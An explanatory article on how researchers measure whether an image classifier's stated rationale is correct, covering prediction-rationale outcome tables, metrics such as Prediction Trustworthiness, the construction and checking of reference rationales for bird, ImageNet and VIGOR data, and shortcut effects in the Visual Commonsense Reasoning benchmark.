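# Measuring whether a vision model's stated rationale is correct

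## What it means for a classifier's stated reason to be correct

An image classifier is a program that names the category a picture belongs to, such as a breed of dog or a type of road sign. Researchers usually grade classifiers by accuracy, the share of pictures they categorize correctly. Newer work also grades the rationale, the stated reason for a prediction. A rationale may be given in words ("because there is a moat") or as the region of the image that the prediction is supposedly based on. A prediction can be correct even when its rationale is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Ma and Peng (2024) show a photograph in which CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, correctly detects a red traffic light. But when they mapped which part of the photograph had produced that answer, the map highlighted a bunch of red balloons.

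An accuracy test scores this as a plain success. The trouble comes with some later photograph, where the balloons hang beside a green light.

Many datasets contain shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data but don't define the category. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, then fail on a cow at the beach. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures contain the same shortcut, so accuracy on them won't reveal it. Testing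 on pictures from elsewhere can reveal it, and so can checking the rationale, which in principle can catch the problem on a single picture.

### How CLIP classifies, and where its reasons come from

Much of the work on rationales uses CLIP, and the way CLIP classifies limits what a "reason" can be. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Each training batch contains N images and their N texts. Training raises the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each of the N real pairs (it is 1 when they point the same way) and lowers it in the other N² − N possible pairs. The batches held 32,768 real pairs, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong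 ones.

To classify a picture, a researcher writes one sentence per category, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. CLIP's prediction is the category whose sentence lies nearest to the image. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(cos(v, t_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(v, t_j) / τ)

Here v is the image's vector, t_k is the vector of the sentence for category k, and τ is a number, learned in training, that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most similar sentence. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that limit, a sentence with a similarity of 0.30 gets e⁵, or roughly 148, times the probability of one with 0.25, so small differences in similarity determine the answer. With this method CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without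 using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

Nothing in the calculation is a reason. It yields one number per sentence, and anyone who wants a rationale has to extract it somehow.

One way to get a reason from a classifier is to include the reason in the sentences it compares with the image. In *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, Mao, Teotia and colleagues (2023) combined every category on their list with every rationale, in the form "This is a photo of X because there is Y", and took the sentences nearest to the image as CLIP's answer and reason. For one picture of a castle, the nearest sentence correctly named the castle but gave a wading bird as the reason. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) instead asked the language model GPT-3 for the visual features that distinguish each category. Their classifier averages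 the image's similarity to those features, so the features are part of the calculation.

The other way is to draw a heat map, which gives each image region a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Li and colleagues study a version of CLIP that divides the image into square patches, and they write the image's vector as a sum of contributions from the patches, v = Σ e_i. The match score between the image and a phrase with vector t is then also a sum over the patches, ⟨v, t⟩ = Σ ⟨e_i, t⟩, and each patch's term is its value on the map. This works for any phrase, so "pointed beak" and "short tail" each get their own map. However, Li and colleagues also give more weight to the layers that matter most for accuracy, and after that step the values no longer add up exactly to the original score.

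### Three questions about one rationale

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "Western Grebe", a North American water bird, and the rationale is "because it has red eyes". Someone who asks whether the rationale is correct could mean any of three things:

- Is it true of the picture? Perhaps the bird has its head under water.
- Is it a good reason for the category? Red eyes have to set grebes apart from similar birds.
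- Did it produce the prediction? The classifier might have given the same label with the eyes painted over, because of the lake.

The grebe example comes from *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), an early paper to draw these distinctions. In its terms, a description is relevant to the image but not necessarily to the class, a definition is relevant to the class but not necessarily to the image, and an explanation is relevant to both. The paper also distinguishes justification, which shows how the visible evidence fits the label, from introspection, which shows how the model reached the label ("because filter 2 has a high activation").

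Whether a rationale is true is easily confused with whether it would be a good reason for the answer. Li and colleagues give a second example, with GPT-4V, an OpenAI chat model. Like CLIP, it is a vision-language model, which means it takes in both images and text. Given a truck whose cab door was open, GPT-4V answered that the door was closed, because the door's line matched the body of the cab and showed no gaps. Li and colleagues label this an incorrect prediction with a correct rationale. Being flush and without gaps is a good reason to call a door closed, but that description can hardly be true of an open door.

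*Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale is to people, or how well it agrees with theirs. *Faithfulness* is how well a rationale describes what produced the model's prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on natural language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confuse the two. They imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it. They also concluded that tests of faithfulness should not use answers that humans have marked as correct, because those answers record what the model should do, while a faithful explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes.

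Most scores for visual rationales measure a kind of plausibility, because they compare the model's rationale with a *reference rationale*, the reason or region that annotators, human or machine, have recorded as correct. Li and colleagues, for instance, compared seven ways of drawing heat maps for the same CLIP model. The maps' overlap with the object's true outline (the area both cover, divided by the area either covers) ranged from 34% to 58%. They took the top figure, from their own method, as a sign of high faithfulness. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it is not, because if the model relied on the background, a faithful map would miss the object.

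The balloon map is also open to doubt. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a person looking at an odd heat map cannot tell whether the error lies in the model or in the method that drew the map. The balloons may have been CLIP's evidence, or they may be an artefact of the method.

### The four outcomes

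Leaving faithfulness aside, if every picture has a trustworthy reference rationale, the prediction and the rationale can each be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes (RR, RW, WR and WW). The first letter stands for the prediction and the second for the rationale. Mao and colleagues used these outcomes to build a benchmark for object recognition. The balloon case is RW because the prediction is right and the rationale is wrong. A case would be WR if the heat map fell squarely on the dog but the model predicted the wrong breed.

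Here is an invented model tested on 100 pictures:

| | Rationale right | Rationale wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | RR = 40 | RW = 30 | 70 |
| Prediction wrong | WR = 10 | WW = 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy is the top row over the total, (RR + RW) / 100 = 70%. *Rationale accuracy*, the share of cases in which the model's rationale agrees with the reference, is the left column over the total, (RR + WR) / 100 = 50%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in a different paper that is also called *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed two further ratios:

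- Prediction Trustworthiness: PT = RR / (RR + RW) = 40 / 70 = 57%
- Inference Reliability: IR = RR / (RR + WR) = 40 / 50 = 80%

PT is the share of correct predictions that have a correct rationale. IR is the share of cases with a correct rationale in which the prediction is also correct.

Accuracy and rationale accuracy alone do not determine either ratio. With 70 correct predictions and 50 correct rationales among 100 pictures, between 20 and 50 pictures must have both, so PT could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. If predictions and rationales were independent, RR would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35, PT would equal the rationale accuracy (50%), and IR would equal the accuracy (70%). The model in the table does somewhat better than this baseline on both ratios. The baseline is useful for comparing models because a more accurate model will tend to have a higher IR even if its evidence has no bearing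 on its answers.

WR also needs some care, because Wang and colleagues draw each heat map for the category that the annotators recorded, whether or not the model predicted it. When the prediction is wrong, the map therefore shows what supported the right answer rather than what led the model to the wrong one.

PT has a weakness as a target: it leaves out every picture that the model gets wrong. Take a second invented model with RR = 35, RW = 15, WR = 15 and WW = 35. Its PT is 35 / 50 = 70%, well above the first model's 57%. Yet it gets both things right on only 35 pictures, where the first model managed 40. PT rose because the model lost proportionally more of its badly supported correct answers than of its well supported ones. The arithmetic is easier to follow in the form

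RR / total = accuracy × PT

which gives 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40 for the first model and 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 for the second.

Real models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues trained one CLIP model further on pictures of dog breeds, once in the ordinary way and once with a method that imitates CLIP's original training. Ordinary training gave the higher PT, 94.2% against 91.6%, but the lower accuracy, 72.4% against 75.7%. Multiplying PT by accuracy gives the share of pictures for which the model was right on both counts, which was 68.2% with ordinary training and 69.3% with the alternative. PT alone doesn't reflect the lower accuracy, but choosing by it is still defensible if a right answer on bad evidence does real harm, since RW was 4.2% with ordinary training and 6.4% with the alternative.

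### Four views on scoring, and where they part

All these ratios presuppose that someone can decide, picture by picture, whether a rationale is right. Researchers do this in four main ways.

The simplest test is to match the words. Mao and colleagues count a rationale as correct if the recorded reason is among the five that CLIP ranks nearest to the image. Other tests check the image region. Wang and colleagues count a rationale as correct if at least half of the heat map's total value falls inside the object. This rule rejects a map that falls mostly on balloons outside the object, but it would accept one that covers the whole bird when the reason was supposed to be the beak.

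The third approach is therefore to **check each claim**. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) gives every concept in a picture, from colours and textures to parts and actions, its own mask, which marks the pixels that belong to it. It then tests whether a model's visual evidence for each concept the model mentions falls in the right place. The opening example is again a traffic light, which a model mentions correctly although its evidence lies elsewhere in the image.

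The remaining approach is to **intervene** by changing something and seeing whether the answer or the stated reason changes. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, exposed vision-language models to biasing cues and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. The reasoning rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, altered the visual evidence that a rationale cited and measured whether the model's decision changed.

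The four approaches differ on two points. The first is whether the reference can be trusted. Matching words, checking regions and checking claims all need a reference, which is often machine-made. GPT-3 wrote the reasons that Mao and colleagues use, and automatic tools drew many of the masks in *VIGOR*. Careful human annotators would not fully solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues say that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", and Wang and colleagues accept a map of a bird's head and a map of its whole body as equally valid evidence.

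Agreement with the reference doesn't establish that a rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues place faithfulness outside the scope of their study. Chen and colleagues define a rationale as the evidence the model used, so they have to measure faithfulness too. Lee and colleagues have evidence that a rationale's fit and its faithfulness don't necessarily improve together. They trained models on written rationales about whether an image is persuasive. The models' own rationales then fitted the images and the decisions better, but the decisions did not become correspondingly more sensitive to changes in the cited evidence. Removing the cited evidence to see whether the answer changes can test faithfulness, but it can't replace comparison with a reference. If a model gives grass as its reason for "cow" and drops that answer when the grass is removed,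 its rationale is faithful but wrong.

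## How reference rationales are made and checked

People can use a field guide to check whether a bird is an American robin, but they have no comparable source for the right reason to call it one. Whoever builds a reference therefore has to choose between recording the features that are right for the category and those visible in the picture.

A *category-level* reference applies a category's whole list of reasons to every picture of that category. An *image-level* reference records which reasons are visible in each picture, and sometimes where. The two differ whenever the picture hides a listed feature, as with a grebe whose head is under water. Li and colleagues use notation that makes this difference precise. Each category y has a list of reasons, and V(x, r) is the set of pixels in image x that show reason r. "Red breast" is on the robin's list for every photograph, but V(x, "red breast")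 is empty when the bird has its back to the camera.

Category-level references take much less work than image-level ones. With five or six reasons per category, a list for ImageNet's 1,000 categories has a few thousand entries, while checking each of its 1.28 million training pictures against its category's reasons would take about seven million judgments.

### Bird attributes from human annotators

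The bird dataset CUB-200-2011 is useful for comparing the two levels because researchers use it in both versions. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species and a list of 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as "wing color: black". For each photograph, one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled the attributes and recorded how certain they were, from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). The dataset also includes the positions of 15 body parts, and later researchers drew masks for some parts. Li and colleagues compare heat maps with masks of the head, beak, tail, wings, eyes and torso. A mask shows where the beak is but not whether it is yellow, so checking "yellow beak" requires both the mask and the attribute label.

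The workers' labels are noisy, and researchers usually clean them before use, following *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The models in that paper predict attributes from the image and then predict the species from those attributes alone, so they need attribute labels for training. The cleaning method takes a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. Researchers usually also drop attributes that belong to fewer than ten species, which leaves 112 of the 312. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses the same vote because it improves performance, but warns that it can harm fairness in some cases.

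Besides removing noise, the vote turns an image-level reference into a category-level one, since all crows now share one list. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the cleaned label matched the worker's original label for about 82% of image-attribute pairs. The figure rose to just 84% when they kept only the labels that workers had marked as definite, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement.

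Some of the mismatches arise because the attribute isn't visible. A species may have grey legs that grass hides in this photograph, but the cleaned label still marks them as present. Others come from variation within a species, where the vote removes the plumage of the rarer sex from the labels. The rest are worker mistakes, such as describing the body and tail of a bird when only its head was in the frame. Only these mistakes are errors in the ordinary sense. When the legs are hidden, the cleaned label correctly describes the species and the worker's label correctly describes the photograph.

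The 82% also overstates agreement on attributes that are present, which are the ones a rationale normally cites. It includes every pair for which both versions mark the attribute as absent, and these matches are easy because a bird with a black beak lacks most of the other beak colors on the list. Without them, the agreement would be lower.

Neither version gives all the reasons for identifying a bird as its species. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image attribute labels, without the photographs. The best classifier named the species correctly in 37.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% by chance and 70% or more for models given the photographs. This test would be pointless with the cleaned labels, because each species has its own fixed combination of labels and could be identified with a simple lookup.

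A model that recognises the species by any means can output the cleaned labels for that species and score perfectly, without having examined a beak or a wing. Koh and colleagues' models agreed with the cleaned labels about 97% of the time, while an observer who marked each photograph as the workers did would agree with them 82% of the time.

A further experiment by Saralajew and colleagues suggests that models do learn this way. They built a model that computes each attribute's score from one small patch of the image, so they could see which patch decided the score. After training on the cleaned labels, the deciding patch lay near the right part for 80% of the head attributes they tested but only 18% of the body attributes. The model often used the head as evidence for the body, wings and tail, presumably because heads identify species well. The model learned more about where to look from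 the noisier per-image labels, which gave figures of 59% and 46%.

Another common dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, has 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and uses 85 attributes. It never had labels for individual images. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that all pictures of the same kind of animal share the same attribute labels. The attributes include "stripes" and "flippers" but also "fierce" and "solitary", which a photograph can hardly show.

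### Rationale trees from GPT-4

Human annotation this detailed has mostly been limited to narrow domains such as birds. To cover ImageNet, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write the rationales. They gave it two worked examples, the American robin and the airliner, and asked for visual concepts that distinguish the next category, each at most five words long and overlapping as little as possible. GPT-4 had to arrange the concepts in a tree with two levels below the category. In the robin's tree, the first level lists the breast, tail, beak and eyes, and the second lists their attributes, which are red for the breast, gray and long for the tail, yellow for the beak and round for the eyes. The collection has over 4,000 unique rationales.

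All of these are category-level, and even the worked example applies "distinguish" loosely, since nearly all birds have round eyes, not just robins. The robin's breast is also red in the prompt but brown in the diagram of the finished trees.

Li and colleagues checked whether the reasons in the trees are factually correct, sufficient to predict the category, and visually distinct from each other. Raters scored each criterion from 1 to 5. For factual correctness, 5 means all the reasons for a category are true, 4 means 75% are, 3 means 50% are, and so on. Four people, most of them graduate students, rated 150 categories in three groups of 50. They used common sense and internet searches, and took about a minute per category. GPT-4o and GPT-4V rated the same categories.

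| Average score | Factually correct | Sufficient | Visually distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people, 150 categories | 4.85 | 4.66 | 4.54 |
| Two GPT-4 models, 150 categories | 4.91 | 4.61 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4o, all 1,000 categories | 4.89 | 4.59 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4V, all 1,000 categories | 4.74 | 4.39 | 4.52 |

The people's scores and the models' scores correlated at 0.82. Li and colleagues used this to justify having the two models rate all 1,000 categories, and 964 of them scored at least 4.0, which they call high quality. On their scale, though, a category can score 4.0 on factual correctness with a quarter of its reasons false, which is at least one reason in a category with five or six.

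Both machine raters are from the same family as the model that wrote the trees. Models from one family are likely to share training material, and therefore errors. If GPT-4 wrongly states that a lizard species has a yellow throat, GPT-4o may well make the same error and give the false reason full marks. In such cases the rating only measures agreement between related models. An independent rater could also miss errors, but would be less likely to miss the same ones.

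The human ratings are only a limited safeguard against this. A correlation of 0.82 means that people and models tended to give their higher scores to the same items, but it would be just as high if the models had added a fixed bonus to every score. The averages are close enough to rule out a large bonus, but near the top of the scale, a small difference in scores can mean a sizeable relative difference in error rates. On factual correctness, the people's average implies that about 4% of reasons are false, while the models' average implies about 2%. The four people also differed among themselves. The strictest scored the trees at 4.78 on average, which implies that 5.5% of reasons are false, and the most lenient scored them at 4.97, which implies less than 1%.

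The 150 categories that people checked may also have been easier than the rest. GPT-4V rated their reasons 4.92 on average for factual correctness, against 4.74 for the full thousand, although GPT-4o's average was 4.89 for both. If GPT-4V's scores are accurate, the unchecked categories contain more false reasons.

Finally, the check covered the lists, not the photographs. A perfect score would establish that robins have red breasts, but not how many of ImageNet's robin pictures show a red breast.

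### Pictures that match a listed reason

Mao and colleagues faced this problem when they built their "doubly right" datasets, which also began with lists from a language model. They asked GPT-3 for visual features useful for distinguishing a category in a photo. For an aircraft carrier, it listed a large flat deck, several aircraft on the deck, elevators and a long runway. The lists contain mistakes. GPT-3's features of sashimi include sushi rice and nori, but sashimi differs from sushi in having no rice. Some entries describe things a picture cannot show, such as that a kimono is "often worn by women on special occasions".

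Mao and colleagues looked for photographs to fit each listed feature rather than attaching the lists to existing photographs, because not every feature is visible in every picture. They ran three Google image searches for each pair of category and feature. For example, the queries for a peacock's crest were "peacock which has a crest of feathers on its head", "a crest of feathers on its head of peacock" and "a photo of peacock because there is a crest of feathers on its head". They took the top 50 images and removed duplicates and incorrect results. They then used the category and feature from the query as the reference for each remaining picture.

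They did this for the category names of six well-known datasets and added a plus sign to the name of each resulting dataset. The smallest, CIFAR-10+, has 10 categories, 63 features and 2,201 pictures, while ImageNet+ has 1,000 categories, 5,810 features and 271,016 pictures. The six datasets have about 399,000 pictures in total.

This makes the reference image-level, provided that the search engine returned what the query described. To check this, Mao and colleagues asked 20 people whether the category and feature matched the content of 200 random pictures. On average, participants judged 86.2% of the annotations correct, with a standard deviation of 8.5. If this is the spread among participants, as the wording suggests, acceptance rates within one standard deviation of the mean ranged from about 78% to 95%. Participants took 20 to 40 minutes, or 6 to 12 seconds per picture.

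Averaging the opinions of 20 people gives a fairly reliable result for these 200 pictures, but with only 200 pictures, the sampling error alone is up to five percentage points either way. The 86.2% also combines six very different datasets. If the sample was proportional to their sizes, about 136 pictures came from ImageNet+ and only one from CIFAR-10+, so the figure is mostly a finding about ImageNet+.

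The participants only confirmed or rejected the recorded feature, so they did not report features missing from the record. Most pictures of a peacock's crest probably also show its blue plumage, but each picture's record contains only the feature from the query. A model that names the plumage therefore disagrees with the reference even when it is right about the picture.

Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025) set out to fill these gaps in *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*. Each category in Mao and colleagues' datasets has about seven listed reasons, but each picture is labeled with only one. Rasekh and colleagues ran an open-vocabulary object detector on the pictures. Given a phrase and an image, the detector marks where it finds the thing named and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers kept every reason with a confidence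 above 0.1, the threshold the detector's developers recommend, which raised the average from one reason per picture to about three.

The threshold of 0.1 is low, but it does not mean that nine in ten of the weakest detections are false, because a detector's confidence is not necessarily its probability of being right. How many are false is unknown. Rasekh and colleagues write that humans supervised the whole process to limit the detector's mistakes and biases, but they report no sample and no error rate. About two of the three reasons per picture are new, and no figure comparable to the 86.2% exists for them. The detector is also better suited to reasons that name an object with a location, such as tusks or a moat, than to reasons like "a deep red color", which is not really an object to detect.

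The new collection is denser but smaller. Its ImageNet version has 218,420 pictures, 994 categories and 4,158 reasons, which is 19% fewer pictures and 28% fewer reasons than the original. Rasekh and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have dropped pictures in which the detector found nothing. If so, the remaining reasons are the ones a detector can find, and models that favour such reasons will look better than models that don't. The extension also can't correct errors in the list of reasons. If GPT-3 wrote that sashimi has rice, the detector can add "rice" to more pictures of sushi mislabelled as sashimi, but it can't remove the entry from the list.

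### Masks for whatever is visible

The VIGOR benchmark starts from the picture instead of the category. To build a vocabulary of things that a picture can show, Chen and colleagues first collected 21,352 candidate terms from existing datasets. They then had three language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) remove terms that were malformed, invisible, compound, or too broad or specific. They kept a term if at least two of the three models kept it, and 3,011 concepts remained after a final clean-up. The test of visibility can be ambiguous. Chen and colleagues give "happy" as an example of a non-visual concept to remove, but they instructed the models to keep it because a facial expression is visible.

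Chen and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to look for concepts in the images that the existing annotations had missed. They kept the 1,000 images with the most concepts, so the benchmark consists of unusually busy scenes.

Each concept in each image needed a mask. Older datasets supplied 18,038 of the 31,433 masks. Candidates for the rest came from three programs that outline whatever a phrase names, a heat map from CLIP, and an average of the attention maps of three vision-language models. An attention map shows how strongly a model draws on each part of the image when it processes a word. Three vision-language models (from the Qwen, InternVL and GLM families) then each reviewed up to five candidates and chose the best one or rejected them all. A mask entered the benchmark if at least two of these models chose it.

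The three verifiers disagreed a lot. The most similar pair made the same choice in 44.5% of 35,748 decisions, the other pairs did so in 32.1% and 27.4%, and all three coincided in 18.3%. Random choices among six options would give about 17% for a pair and 3% for all three, so the verifiers did respond to the images, but not very uniformly. These figures also determine how often a majority existed at all. Adding the three pair rates counts each unanimous decision three times, so one has to subtract the unanimous rate twice:

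0.445 + 0.321 + 0.274 − 2 × 0.183 = 0.674

In a third of the decisions, each verifier chose differently, so no mask was kept. When there was a majority, it was two to one almost three quarters of the time. Chen and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that the verifiers complement each other and a reason to require a majority. That is reasonable, but agreement between two models is weak evidence when most pairs of models agree so rarely, and people had to check the outcome.

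Three people rated 500 of the verification results on a five-point scale. Their ratings were 82.6% positive, 4.73% neutral and 12.67% negative. A positive rating can also endorse a decision to reject every candidate, so the last column below comes closer than the 82.6% figure to the share of masks that are correct. It gives the share of accepted masks that each of the three reviewers considered valid.

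| Kind of concept | Masks in VIGOR | Results rated | Positive ratings | Accepted masks valid, by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, edges | 1,993 | 111 | 79.0% | 65%, 67%, 91% |
| Textures, materials, shapes | 1,214 | 53 | 78.6% | 70%, 78%, 83% |
| Objects, parts | 23,863 | 302 | 84.9% | 84%, 88%, 93% |
| Actions, spatial relations | 4,363 | 34 | 80.4% | 88%, 69%, 81% |

Objects have the best results, as expected for things with clear outlines, but the other kinds have too few results (34 or 53) to rank. The reviewers disagreed more about colors and edges. Two rejected a third of the accepted masks, while the other rejected fewer than a tenth. All three agreed on whether to give a positive rating for 68.5% of these results, compared with 80.1% for objects. They may have disagreed partly because the question is unclear, since it isn't obvious which pixels are the evidence for "red"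 when a red car stands in front of a reddish wall. Chen and colleagues say the masks may be coarse as long as they reliably capture the supporting region.

When the reviewers and the verifiers disagreed, the verifiers had wrongly rejected a valid mask in 55.8% of cases and wrongly accepted a bad one in 44.2%. The majority rule leans only slightly towards caution. The masks from older datasets went into the benchmark without passing the panel.

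Chen and colleagues also consider whether the construction is circular, since the benchmark tests models from the Qwen and InternVL families. They answer that the verifiers only choose between masks that other tools proposed, and that no single family can decide alone. This answer does not address circularity in the proposals themselves. For colors and edges, the panel relied more on proposals from attention maps, and the benchmark's main test compares models' attention maps with the masks. A good score can therefore partly reflect a similarity between one model's attention and another's. The overlap is indirect, because the models that supplied the attention maps are not among those tested. However, one of these models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, was also on the panel and could vote for a proposal it had helped to make.

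VIGOR annotates each image individually, so it avoids a problem with category lists, which can include parts such as breasts and legs that are hidden in a given image. However, its concepts are not reasons for any particular classification. A mask for "sky" marks where the sky is, and it would be the right region for a model that mentions the sky, whether or not the sky is relevant to what the model is trying to recognise.

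### Whether a model should use the reason

The people in these studies judged whether reasons were true, sufficient, distinct, visible or well outlined, but were not asked whether a classifier should rely on them. That question matters especially for surroundings, which the lists include along with features of the object itself. GPT-3's features of a yard include a house, and the animal attributes include "plains". Both are often true and visible, and both help to predict the category, as grass helps to predict cows. A participant who sees a yard with a house behind it will mark the annotation as correct.

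Mao and colleagues say they aimed for robust attributes such as shape and parts, not backgrounds, but they asked GPT-3 only for features that help distinguish the category. Li and colleagues' sufficiency score comes closest to the missing question because it measures how well the reasons support the category. But a shortcut may also be enough to predict the category in most pictures.

In some fields, the rule for assigning labels also determines which reasons are correct. Koh and colleagues also used 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis, for which radiologists had assessed features such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space on each X-ray. Radiologists use these features directly when they assign the arthritis grade. A model that graded knees by a hospital's metal marker would break the grading rule even if its grades were correct. There is no such rule for yards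 or castles, so whoever compiles the reference has to decide whether the house or the moat should count as a reason.

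## Scoring a rationale by matching it to listed reasons

A researcher with a list of accepted reasons can have the model choose from the list and check whether it picked the recorded one. Anyone can read a reason in words, while a heat map often takes expertise to interpret. Words can also be more specific than highlighted regions. Mao and colleagues point out that one highlighted area may contain a color, a texture and a shape, and the map doesn't show which of them the model used. Because the list is fixed, a program can score hundreds of thousands of pictures without anyone judging how good a sentence is.

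Zellers, Bisk and colleagues also chose a format for ease of scoring when they introduced the Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) test in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018). They made it multiple-choice to avoid grading free text, because the automatic measures of the time often scored incorrect machine-written sentences above correct human ones.

### Choosing one rationale out of four

VCR has 290,000 questions about 110,000 scenes from films. The model first picks one of four answers, then receives the correct answer and picks one of four rationales for it. It scores only if both choices are right, so random guessing succeeds in 1/4 × 1/4 = 6.25% of cases. In one scene, someone points a gun at another person, and the correct answer is that a bank robbery is under way and the target is the manager. The correct rationale cites what looks like a bank vault in the background, but the three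 wrong rationales also mention banks or robbers.

Crowd workers wrote the correct answers and rationales, and the wrong options are correct ones from other questions. Each text appears once as a right option and three times as a wrong one, so a model can't succeed just by learning what right options usually sound like. To choose the wrong options, a program looks for the assignment with the highest total weight, where the weight of giving response j to query i is

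W_ij = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

P_rel is a language model's estimate of how relevant the response is to the query, and P_sim is the response's estimated similarity to the query's own correct response. A good wrong option is therefore relevant to the query but different in meaning from the correct response. λ sets the balance between the two, and Zellers and colleagues chose a value at which people still chose correctly over 90% of the time.

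The precaution worked when the model had only the four options. BERT, a text-only language model, then picked the right rationale in 26.2% of cases, barely above the 25% expected by chance. But when it also had the question and the correct answer, still without the image, it picked the right one in 64.5%. Zellers and colleagues' own model, R2C, had the image too and reached 67.3%. The image seems to have mattered much more for the answers, where BERT scored 53.9% and R2C 65.1%. These are two different models, but removing the visual features from R2C had a similar effect, lowering its accuracy by 10.7 points on answers and 4.0 on rationales.

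Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, explained how a model can score so well without using the image. VCR refers to people with tags such as "person 2", and the workers who wrote the texts tended to repeat the tags. In 65.2% of the rationale questions, the correct rationale shares the most tags with the question and answer. To test whether models exploit this, Ye and Kovashka replaced the tags in correct options with pronouns and put the question's tag into the wrong options, which hardly changes the meaning. On the 16,154 questions about a single person, four models' average rationale accuracy fell from 70.0% to 64.4%.

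A drop of under six points means the tags explain only part of the models' success. Ye and Kovashka found a much larger effect when they hid the one word in each option whose removal would hurt performance most. R2C's rationale accuracy fell from 67.2% to 47.0%, even though the rationales are about 16 words long. Over a quarter of the hidden words were person tags, and others were pronouns and full stops. However, this method sometimes hides a word that matters, such as "restaurant" in an option that is wrong because the scene isn't in a restaurant. A person would also find that question harder, so the 20-point drop overstates the models' reliance on trivial clues.

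Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, removed the question but kept the image and the correct answer. Rationale accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 66.3% for one model, R2C, and from 70.5% to 70.4% for another, CCN. They concluded that the models choose a rationale mainly by the words it shares with the answer. The result is compatible with that but doesn't establish it. Answers in VCR are full sentences that often imply the question, and a rationale is supposed to support the answer, so even a careful reader might do almost as well without the question.

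Replacing some words with synonyms also lowered R2C's rationale accuracy, to 54.7%. The drop may be partly due to the replacement tool, which turned "about to start singing" into "around to begin singing". The clearest evidence of a shortcut is still BERT's 64.5% accuracy with no image. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) finds the same problem in newer models, especially when they choose rationales.

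BERT got both the answer and the rationale right in 35.0% of VCR cases without seeing any images, more than five times the 6.25% chance level. A low chance level makes lucky guesses rare, but it doesn't prevent a model from using shortcuts. Some descriptions of VCR overlook this. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, says the low chance level makes shortcuts "extremely unlikely".

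VCR results also provide little evidence of whether a model's answer and its rationale are connected. R2C got both right in 44.0% of cases, and the figure would be 43.8% (0.651 × 0.673) if the two were independent. When its answer was right, its rationale was also right 67.6% of the time (PT = 44.0 / 65.1), almost the same as its overall rationale accuracy of 67.3%. This is because the model receives the correct answer before it picks a rationale, so it never has to defend a wrong answer of its own. Researchers also often train separate models for the two steps.

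The top entry on the official leaderboard, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, has since matched the human score. It dates from July 2024 and got both parts right in 85.0% of cases. The human score comes from only 200 questions, on which five workers voted, so it could be off by about five points either way. Many high-scoring models trained on VCR's own questions, including the one in *Draw-and-Understand* (2024), which reached 80.65%. GPT-4 scored 56.2% in March 2023 with only four examples, but that model is long out of date. Ye and Kovashka tested models with rationale accuracies around 70%, so their results don't show how much the newer models use the same shortcuts.

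The leaderboard requires models to choose an answer before seeing the rationales, because the rationales reveal the answer. *MMCOMET* (2026) also hides the answer, so a model has to pick the rationale from the question and image. The model can then no longer use overlap between the answer and the rationale, but it can still use overlap between the question and the rationale. *Generating Rationales in Visual Question Answering* (Ayyubi, Tanjim and colleagues, 2020) had models write their own rationales instead of choosing from a list, so the rationales could no longer be automatically scored as right or wrong.

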